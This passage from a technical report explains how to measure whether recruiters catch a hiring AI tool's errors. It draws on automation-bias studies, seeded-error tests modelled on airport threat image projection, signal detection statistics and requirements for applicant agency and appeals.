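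*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary clinical work, reports a result that looks more reassuring. It checked whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, and a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that people don't always adopt a machine's output. But the analysis did not count wrong outputs, so it doesn't show how often physicians detected them.

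### People with AI compared with AI alone

A recruiter who catches some of an AI system's errors can still make the overall result worse by overturning correct recommendations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to estimate how often people improve on the AI. Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

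People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Reviewing "invite" and "reject" recommendations is a decision task. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant.

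The result also depended on who was better to begin with. If people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
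| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, and that people who are bad at it, such as those who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, don't know when to overrule the AI.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few studies had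 tested the AI alone, and the researchers' checks on the agents' work were small. Still, an almost entirely new set of studies showed the same pattern.

The dermatology experiment fits it too. CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), while the physicians, using their judgement, were right in 82.6 per cent. They would have done better on average by always accepting CORA's answer.

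Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic. They reanalysed its 74 papers and found that the typical study lasted one session and gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. In the only 10 studies that did, people working with AI tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they tended to fall short (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference is tentative, partly because no study compared the same task with and without feedback. Feedback plausibly helps, though, because people can hardly learn when to distrust a tool if they never find out when it was wrong, as happens to recruiters with the applicants they reject.

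Recruiters can meet both targets in the hiring tool's specification and still make more wrong decisions than the AI alone. If they exactly meet the targets, they miss 60 of the tool's 300 monthly errors and wrongly overturn 285 correct recommendations, for a total of 345 wrong decisions. To do better than the tool alone at a detection rate of 80 per cent, they must overturn fewer than 240 of the 5,700 correct recommendations, or about 4.2 per cent. With the rates from *EduPanel*, there would be 738 wrong decisions.

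A simple count gives all errors equal weight, although a wrong rejection does more harm than a wrong invitation. The team could therefore keep the 5 per cent limit for correct rejections that recruiters overturn and set a stricter limit for correct invitations that they overturn.

### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the most relevant experiment for hiring, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

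A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely, although most would have earned more by always doing so. Even so, the recommendations changed the outcome:

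| Condition | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The gender bias disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

Participants' own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions. Oversight therefore failed in two ways, as people accepted some discriminatory recommendations and overrode fair ones in favour of applicants they already preferred. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

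The experiment is a limited test of oversight because participants earned money for picking good performers, not for preventing discrimination, and knew only six facts about each applicant. Recruiters whose job is to look for unfair rejections might do better. In follow-up interviews, however, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The hiring team can provide this, for example by stating that a career break is never a reason for rejection.

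Results like these bear on a wider criticism of oversight laws. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that oversight policies assume without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the official who reviews the output. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the argument to companies, which they accuse of using the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green slogans.

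In the 2024 meta-analysis, when the AI was better than people, people working with it did worse than the AI alone but still did much better than people working alone (g = 0.74). Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far when they also take the meta-analysis to mean that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

Others accept much of Green's evidence but draw a different conclusion. An article in The Parliament Magazine notes that British child welfare experts did correct erroneous algorithmic advice, and that drivers have successfully intervened when their autonomous cars got into danger. Because oversight works in some settings and fails in many others, the article argues that the AI Act should require tests of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also accepts that oversight can add bias or create an illusion of control, and sets out a framework for designing and documenting it. *Challenges of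 Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the seminar behind that framework, says organisations can only make oversight effective by repeatedly evaluating it and changing the design.

The experiments support Green's doubt about the assumption, but not a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. They didn't test whether agencies buy worse algorithms because a person will review the output, which would take evidence about purchasing decisions. Testing reviewers addresses the doubt about oversight better than the worry about purchasing, since an agency can still use a reviewer who passed an easy test to justify a poor algorithm. It would be sensible for the software company to decide whether the tool is good enough to sell before counting on recruiters to correct its errors.

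### What raises or lowers performance

Experience in the task helps, but studies disagree about how much. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still misread most of the wrongly labelled images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers and 20 brain scans, found no such effect among its most experienced readers, who rated 63.3 per cent of the affected scans as unremarkable with or without the AI's false findings. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent when they were shown the false findings. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts are immune.

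Training people about AI appears to protect them from its errors less than one might hope. In a randomised trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. About 70 per cent consulted it. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to one group. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored about 14 points less. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports less automation bias among cadets at the US military academy (3.9 per cent) than in the general public (9.0 per cent), but cadets differ from the public in more than their training.

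The evidence on time per case is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Neither source gives a figure the team could use to predict how many more errors recruiters would miss at 72 seconds per application than at four minutes.

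Laboratory results are also hard to apply to the workplace because AI errors are rarer there. The simulated mammography system was wrong in 30 per cent of cases in the main set, whereas the hiring tool is wrong in 5 per cent. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent). At a 5 per cent error rate, a recruiter who spends four minutes on each application meets a wrong recommendation about once every 80 minutes. Such gaps could make recruiters less watchful, so a test with frequent errors may overstate the share they catch at work.

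Explanations have produced the most contradictory results. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, whereas the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that provided them. Feedback may explain the conflict. In a reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations were associated with better results than either person or AI alone when people also received feedback (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero), and with worse results when they didn't (g = −0.31). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations reduced over-reliance if they made the output easy to check. For example, a recruiter who reads "rejected because the required licence is missing" can look for the licence, while "low overall fit" gives them nothing to check. Checkable sources can still mislead, as CORA's citations did.

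Warnings and confidence figures are easy to add, but the evidence that they help is weak. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence, and the warning about discrimination in the hiring experiment didn't make people follow the generic AI less than the fair one. A system can instead withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but led people to miss more of the cases they were looking for. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried showing people a model's two best answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence. This helped when the model was right and made no meaningful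 difference when it was wrong.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. However, the physicians who used CORA still over-relied on it, even though they had all answered first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after making their own diagnosis. In neither case did they clearly outperform the AI alone. Deciding first also takes time, so the team should test whether it still works at four minutes per application.

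Accountability probably matters, but little evidence quantifies its effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that automation bias varies with, and Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions. But as the hiring and lending professionals show, people who feel answerable mainly to their employer may not look for errors that harm only applicants.

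Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than any of these changes to the screen. In the 2026 update, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task, although this correlation across studies does not prove causation. In hiring, the tool could check formal qualifications while recruiters judge career histories without seeing a recommendation.

### Choosing the hiring tool's targets

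An engineer can assume that people will miss many wrong outputs, even when they are experienced, trained and confident. For errors that take judgement to spot, a detection rate of 30 to 50 per cent is a reasonable first guess. An engineer who sets a target of 80 per cent needs a reason to expect better, such as errors that a recruiter can confirm by looking at one line of the CV. The engineer can also assume that recruiters will overturn some correct recommendations and introduce their own preferences.

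No published figure can replace measurements with the employer's own recruiters, tool and workload. The team needs at least these:

- the detection rate for each type of error, at the real pace and with errors as rare as the test can afford
- the false override rate, separately for "invite" and "reject"
- the accuracy of recruiters alone and of the tool alone on the same applications
- the recruiters' overrides broken down by applicants' gender, nationality and other protected characteristics

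The target for the share of errors recruiters catch depends on how much harm is acceptable, so the team shouldn't lower it to 45 per cent just because recruiters caught only 45 per cent in a pilot. The pilot shows only whether the current arrangement meets the target. If the tool makes 300 wrong recommendations a month, recruiters miss 60 when they catch 80 per cent and 165 when they catch 45 per cent. If they still caught only 45 per cent, the software company would have to cut the tool's wrong recommendations to about 109 a month to bring the number missed down to 60.

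## Testing an oversight arrangement with seeded errors

The hiring team still has to find out whether its own recruiters overturn at least 80 per cent of the tool's wrong recommendations and at most 5 per cent of its correct ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test an oversight arrangement. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can run an experiment to count the errors that overseers catch while monitoring the system.

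The sample checklist items, taken from Article 14 of the AI Act, are whether overseers know that they may trust the system too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick all three for the hiring tool even if the recruiters miss most of its errors. A longer checklist doesn't solve this, because there is always another item to add, such as a required skill or a maximum shift length. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

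An experiment shows directly whether the oversight works, but it takes staff time and people who know how to design user studies, and the result may not hold for another employer or another tool. The three researchers suggest running an experiment only if the checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but an arrangement that clearly passes the checklist can still fail in practice, and in that case nobody would run the experiment. For a high-risk tool, it seems better to use the checklist to decide when the arrangement is ready for an experiment, since there is no point in testing how alert recruiters are if the override button doesn't work.

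### Sensitivity and bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such experiments with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. In the hiring example, the signal is a wrong recommendation:

| | Recruiter overturns it | Recruiter accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | Hit | Miss |
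| Correct recommendation | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the hit rate (H), and the false override rate is the false alarm rate (F). Together they reveal two things about the recruiters. Sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Response bias is how readily they overturn a recommendation when they have some doubt about it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c):

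d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the recruiters catch 84 per cent of wrong recommendations and overturn 5 per cent of correct ones. Then z(H) is 0.99 and z(F) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.6. Recruiters who overturned recommendations at random would have a d′ of zero, however many they overturned. The experts in *EduPanel*, with rates of 44 and 10 per cent, had a d′ of about 1.1.

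The bias of the hiring tool's recruiters is about 0.3. A positive value means that they lean towards accepting the tool's recommendations. Recruiters with the same sensitivity can have quite different error rates if their bias differs:

| Recruiters | Detection rate | False override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to overturn | 72% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| As in the example | 84% | 5% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
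| Quick to overturn | 90% | 9% | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The distinction helps the team choose a remedy. If d′ is low, recruiters can't see the errors, so they need more time, training or information. If d′ is high but the detection rate is low, they can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones but overturn too few, so clearer rules or more authority may be enough.

A single accuracy score can miss a change in people's bias towards one answer. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

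According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a bias towards accepting an AI's advice helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are. The hiring tool is right 95 per cent of the time, so recruiters with no bias either way would probably overturn it too often.

### Where to plant the errors

Seeded errors are wrong recommendations that testers plant. They should include both obvious mistakes, such as a mixed-up CV, and subtle ones, such as rejecting someone over a career break.

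AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, proposes building into the system a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later for training. In the agency's example of a smart insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor must notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because in a live system a doctor who missed the planted dose would send it to a patient. The tests should still use the same kind of data and cases as in real use.

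Airports plant errors during live work through threat image projection, in which X-ray machines show screeners stored images of guns, bombs and knives. The EU's 2015 aviation security rules, published on EUR-Lex, allow the machine either to add a threat to the image of a passenger's bag or to show a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside. The screener gets no warning, but a message afterwards shows whether a threat was projected. The system must keep each screener's results for at least 12 months.

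Airports test live partly because real bombs are so rare that screeners could work for years without seeing one, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. Projected threats make the search less monotonous and give screeners feedback they would otherwise never get. The airport also learns how well its staff work under normal conditions. The practice is fairly safe because a screener who misses a projected gun has let nothing dangerous through. If the screener spots it, they have to examine the bag again without the projection.

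A planted error in a real person's job application has no such protection, since a recruiter who misses it might reject a suitable applicant. The team could copy the whole-bag version and put invented applicants into the live queue. After the recruiter's decision, the software would withdraw each one before it took a real applicant's place on the shortlist, and show the recruiter whether the recommendation had been wrong. This departs from AESIA's advice but seems to meet its concern, provided the withdrawal never fails, which a tester should check first.

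### What airports have found

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a detection rate for projected threats of 88 per cent at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80 and 90 per cent. These rates are well above those in most of the AI experiments, but the tasks differ because screeners look for physical objects they have trained to recognise, and nobody shows them a recommendation first.

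The rates also overstate how well screeners detect real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Screeners who did better on projections also did better in the covert tests, so projections are useful for comparing screeners and for following changes over time.

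Part of the gap may come from projections that look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and about a third showed a visual flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those projected onto bags. Recruiters could also learn to recognise invented applicants, for example if none of them has a social media profile. The team can check by asking a few recruiters to pick out the invented applications from a mixed pile. If they do better than chance, the invented applications need to be more realistic.

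Seeded errors also become less useful over time. The airport's average detection rate rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they had become familiar with the images. As scores approach 90 per cent, it becomes harder to tell which screeners are better, so Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images.

The airport's data also lacked a usable record of false alarms, so the researchers could not calculate sensitivity or bias. The hiring team can avoid this problem by including invented applicants with correct recommendations as well.

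### How many seeded errors are enough

If recruiters catch 84 of 100 seeded errors, it's tempting to conclude that they have met the 80 per cent requirement. But another 100 errors might have produced 79 or 88. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, is:

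(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96.

| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval | Shows at least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 of 100 | 84% | 76% to 90% | No |
| 336 of 400 | 84% | 80.1% to 87.3% | Just |

Even with 400 errors, the result depends partly on luck. Recruiters with a true detection rate of 84 per cent would catch 336 or more only about half the time, while recruiters with a true rate of 88 per cent would almost always pass. A team that wants to be confident of passing therefore has to aim well above the threshold or use more errors.

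The team should set the number of seeded errors and the pass mark before the test. Suppose the recruiters catch 78 per cent of errors on average, which is too low. They still have about a 9 per cent chance of catching at least 84 out of 100 in a single test. If the company runs five such tests and reports only the best, the chance that it reports a score of at least 84 rises to more than a third.

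Realistic tests take a lot of recruiters' time. If 5 per cent of the recommendations in the test are wrong, as in real work, including 400 wrong ones requires 8,000 applications. At four minutes each, these take 533 hours to review, more than the recruiters spend on real applications in a month. Raising the share of errors to 20 per cent cuts this to 2,000 applications and 133 hours, but recruiters will probably be more watchful than usual. Testers can avoid most of the extra work by planting errors in the live queue. Adding about 133 invented applicants with wrong recommendations each month would give about 400 in a quarter and take nine hours a month to review.

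The false override rate is calculated separately, from the 1,600 correct recommendations in the test with 2,000 applications. For the whole confidence interval to lie below 5 per cent, recruiters can overturn at most 62 of these recommendations, or 3.9 per cent.

These intervals treat every decision as independent. If four recruiters made the decisions and one is much weaker than the others, the real uncertainty is larger, so the testers should also look at each recruiter's results.

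However, they should be cautious about individual scores. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, meaning the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough, which is adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 threats. If 400 seeded errors are divided among four recruiters, each sees only 100, which is too few to justify sending one of them for retraining.

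### Whether recruiters reduce errors and harm

EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". On a simple count of errors, recruiters who only just meet both targets fail this test, and so do recruiters with rates of 84 and 5 per cent. The recruiters with those rates remove 252 of the tool's 300 errors, leaving 48, but create 285 new ones, so the total rises to 333.

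To break even at that detection rate, they need a false override rate below about 4.4 per cent (252 ÷ 5,700). *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes the aim of detecting errors from what it calls synergy, in which people and AI together outperform either alone. Recruiters with a detection rate of 84 per cent and a false override rate of 5 per cent detect errors well but don't achieve synergy.

The recruiters could break even with the same sensitivity if they were slightly less willing to overturn recommendations. They would then catch 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and overturn about 3.6 per cent of correct ones, for a total of about 265 errors. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best bias depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the observer is, and the benefits and harms of each outcome. If all errors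 count equally, the best bias for these recruiters is the one that produces the fewest errors, about 168. With that bias, they would catch only 58 per cent of wrong recommendations and overturn fewer than 1 per cent of correct ones.

That result conflicts with the 80 per cent requirement, which makes sense only if some errors matter more than others. To weigh them, the team must separate wrong rejections from wrong invitations. Suppose the 300 wrong recommendations are 200 rejections and 100 invitations, the correct ones are 4,600 rejections and 1,100 invitations, and the team decides that a wrong rejection is five times as harmful as a wrong invitation. The table compares the tool alone with two groups of recruiters, each of which catches 84 per cent of errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct recommendations overall. The first group overturns correct rejections and correct invitations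 at the same rate. The second overturns 15 per cent of correct invitations but only 2.6 per cent of correct rejections.

| | Tool alone | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants wrongly rejected | 200 | 87 | 197 |
| Applicants wrongly invited | 100 | 246 | 136 |
| All errors | 300 | 333 | 333 |
| Harm, with wrong rejections counted five times | 1,100 | 681 | 1,121 |

The first group makes more errors than the tool but reduces the harm by more than a third. For them, oversight is worthwhile if a wrong rejection does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a wrong invitation. The second group has the same overall rates but does slightly more harm than the tool alone. Both groups would pass a specification that limits only the overall false override rate, but the second would fail one with a stricter limit on overrides of correct invitations. The factor of five is a value judgement,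 and the team should record who made it and why.

### Why override rates, review times and training records mislead

Employers already have figures on how often recruiters override the tool, how long they take and what training they have had. All three are easier to collect than a detection rate, but they can look good even when oversight is poor.

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell whether recruiters were catching errors or overturning recommendations at random. Recruiters who overturn 84 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of correct ones overturn 537 of the month's 6,000 recommendations, or about 9 per cent. A recruiter who overturned 9 per cent at random would have the same override rate but catch only 27 of the 300 errors. That recruiter would miss the other 273 and overturn 513 correct recommendations, making 786 wrong decisions.

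Long review times don't prove careful review either. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who only received a recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly. The employer can still use very short times to raise an alarm.

Training records show what people attended, and even expertise may help with only part of the problem. Benk and Miller found that participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their bias was no different. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result may not hold for recruiters. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that experience will stop staff from being swayed by a recommendation.

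These figures are most useful alongside a seeded test. If recruiters detect 84 per cent of the seeded errors and the override rate then halves over the next two months, either the tool has improved or the recruiters have started to accept its recommendations without checking them properly. The employer can't tell which from the override rate, but the drop is a reason to repeat the test.

### When nobody knows the right answer

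Seeded errors can't cover borderline candidates or many questions of fairness, because nobody can say what the correct recommendation would have been.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection can also be applied to unfair outputs, but that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Otherwise, two recruiters could reach opposite verdicts on the same rejection and both be right by their own standards. *Automation bias in the AI Act* asks whether the provider's view of fairness would bind the employer's overseers. It adds that ideas about the right outcome can change over time, and concludes that expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove automation bias.

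To turn expert opinion into a test, the team could ask five experienced recruiters to judge each borderline application independently, without seeing the tool's recommendation. Cases on which all five agree can go into the seeded test. The team should report the other cases separately, as a measure of how often recruiters agree with the panel, and should not call the disagreements errors.

The other option needs no correct answer. Testers write two versions of an application that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as a career break, and give them to different recruiters with the same recommendation to reject. If recruiters confirm the rejection in 70 per cent of cases with the career break and 50 per cent without it, something is wrong, even if nobody can say which applicants deserved an interview. However, recruiters who treat everyone equally badly would pass, so this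 test can't replace measuring the detection rate.

### When to repeat the test

Langer, Lazar and Baum do not say how often to repeat an experiment, but mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. AESIA advises particular attention whenever a new version changes the data or the model. A new model can make different kinds of errors, so the seeded errors may need to change too. For example, if a new version no longer rejects people for career breaks but misreads foreign qualifications, a test with the old errors would measure how well overseers catch an error the system no longer makes.

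The hiring specification already requires a test before each release and every quarter. The employer should add one when it replaces a recruiter, recruits for a new type of job or cuts the time per application.

The testers should also spread the seeded errors over whole working days. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. A test of one fresh hour on a quiet morning may therefore overstate how well the recruiters catch errors.

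Small repeat tests can miss a real decline. If recruiters caught 84 of 100 seeded errors last quarter and 74 this quarter, the difference could be due to chance. The employer could decide in advance that a fall of that size triggers a full test with 400 errors, and that recruiters get more time per application until that test is finished.

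## Specifying and measuring the agency of users and affected people

None of the five requirements in the hiring tool's specification gives applicants a way to act. Even good oversight by recruiters does not give them one, so the team has to specify agency separately.

Kowald and colleagues think agency is probably harder to verify than AI literacy, an understandable system or oversight. They add that a lack of agency may be easier to establish, for example when a system noticeably limits what people can do. An engineer can therefore list the ways people lose agency and write a requirement to prevent each one.

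### Five properties to specify

Pratesi and Siebert explain in *Human Agency and Oversight* that the EU's expert group wanted people to have the knowledge and tools to deal with a system, to be able to challenge it where possible, and to be free of unfair manipulation. The table lists five properties based on these aims, plus the ability to decline. Its thresholds are starting values.

| Property | Requirement for applicants | Requirement for recruiters |
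|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI is involved | At least 95% can say, after applying, that software scores applications | At least 95% can point out which parts of the screen come from the tool |
| Understanding enough to decide | At least 80% of rejected applicants can pick out what the recommendation relied on | At least 90% pass the written test already in the specification |
| Freedom from manipulation | Redesigning the choice screen changes the share who choose human assessment by at most 5 points | Redesigning the buttons changes the override rate by at most 1 point |
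| Being able to decline or leave | Applicants who decline scoring wait no longer and do no worse than identical applicants who accept it | Recruiters can decide a case without seeing the recommendation |
| Being able to contest a result and have it changed | A different recruiter decides 95% of appeals within 10 working days and reverses at least 90% of seeded wrong rejections | The software company answers 95% of fault reports within 10 working days and fixes confirmed faults by an agreed date |

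Most of these measures require data from people, because documents can't supply it. A notice on the careers page shows that the employer published the information, but only applicants can show whether they read it. The team could give 200 rejected applicants a list of six facts, three of them false, and ask which ones the recommendation relied on. At least 172 would have to answer correctly for the 95 per cent confidence interval to lie entirely above 80 per cent. In a more demanding test, the team would send volunteers a rejection based on an obvious mistake, such as a claim that they lack a licence listed on their CV, and count how many realise that they have grounds to appeal.

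Comparing how people respond to two designs is more informative than asking them whether a system manipulated them, because they may not detect the kind of influence that worried the expert group. A tester could show half of the volunteers "assessment by a person" as a grey link under a large green button, and show the other half two equal buttons. If 3 per cent choose a person on the first screen and 20 per cent on the second, the design is steering them. The comparison doesn't show whether the steering counts as manipulation. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites an argument that designers need to specify where influence ends and manipulation begins, which here means justifying the 5-point limit.

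The option to decline scoring by the tool means little if applicants can only do so by not applying, or if the human route is a slow queue of applications that nobody reads. Testers can check by submitting pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one declines scoring, then comparing the waiting times and results.

### What an appeal can and cannot do

The share of appeals decided on time is easy to measure, but an employer can improve it by hiding the appeal form. The team can check that applicants can find the form by asking volunteers to look for it and counting how many succeed within, say, three minutes.

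Measuring speed also doesn't show whether an appeal can succeed, so the table includes seeded wrong rejections, which testers appeal as invented applicants. The team should include some correct rejections too, as in the recruiters' test.

Even a good appeals process cannot replace review before the decision. Recruiters who catch 84 per cent of wrong recommendations can still wrongly reject 87 of the roughly 4,540 applicants they turn down each month. If 5 per cent of rejected applicants appeal, and those wrongly rejected appeal no more often than others, the employer receives 227 appeals, only about four of them from the 87. Applicants rarely know how they compare with the people who got interviews, so many have no reason to suspect a mistake. Telling them which criterion they failed would help them more than deciding appeals faster.

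### Where recruiters and applicants conflict

*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people who take the initiative with a system, people who react to it, and people who passively experience its decisions. It places job and loan applicants in the passive group when a system helps decide their applications. A recruiter mostly reacts to a hiring tool's recommendations. An appeal or a right to decline gives the applicant a more active role, but often reduces the recruiter's agency.

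Appeals and opt-outs also take recruiters' time. The employer's four recruiters have 480 hours a month for reviewing, and ordinary review takes 400. At 20 minutes each, 227 appeals take another 76 hours. If 600 applicants decline scoring and each of their applications takes eight minutes instead of four, that adds 40 hours, for a total of 516. The employer must then hire a fifth recruiter or spend less time on each application, which would probably lower the detection rate for everyone else.

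A different conflict arises when recruiters can tell the tool to favour certain universities. This gives them more control over the tool, but applicants are then judged on a criterion that was not in the advertisement. The applicant's agency should usually come first, because the applicant has a job at stake and recruiters are given discretion so that they can make good decisions. The team could let recruiters adjust only criteria that appear in the advertisement.

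Teams easily overlook applicants because many checklists mention only users. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into verification activities. Its three checks on "user autonomy" cover informed consent, adjustable preferences and a way to switch AI functions on or off. A company could provide all three to recruiters and none to applicants. The paper also labels each activity as a control, which checks processes and safeguards, or a test, which checks how the system behaves. All seven activities for agency and oversight are controls, whereas five of the seven for robustness are tests.

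### Asking people how much control they have

Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers have tried to measure agency more directly, but they don't agree on what it is. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. Many used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, and few defined either. Some papers were about people's experience of being in control, and others were about their material influence on a situation. *Toward Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Users' Digital Well-Being* reports that 147 of 240 papers dealt with autonomy, but some meant the technology's autonomy from people.

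Most questionnaires measure the experience of agency. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents 13 statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do", that people rate from 1 to 7. Its developers tried it on 236 students and then on 408 members of the public. The answers fell into two groups, one about having agency and one about lacking it, with reliabilities of about 0.75 to 0.80. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, the new scores correlated with their first scores at 0.78 and 0.74.

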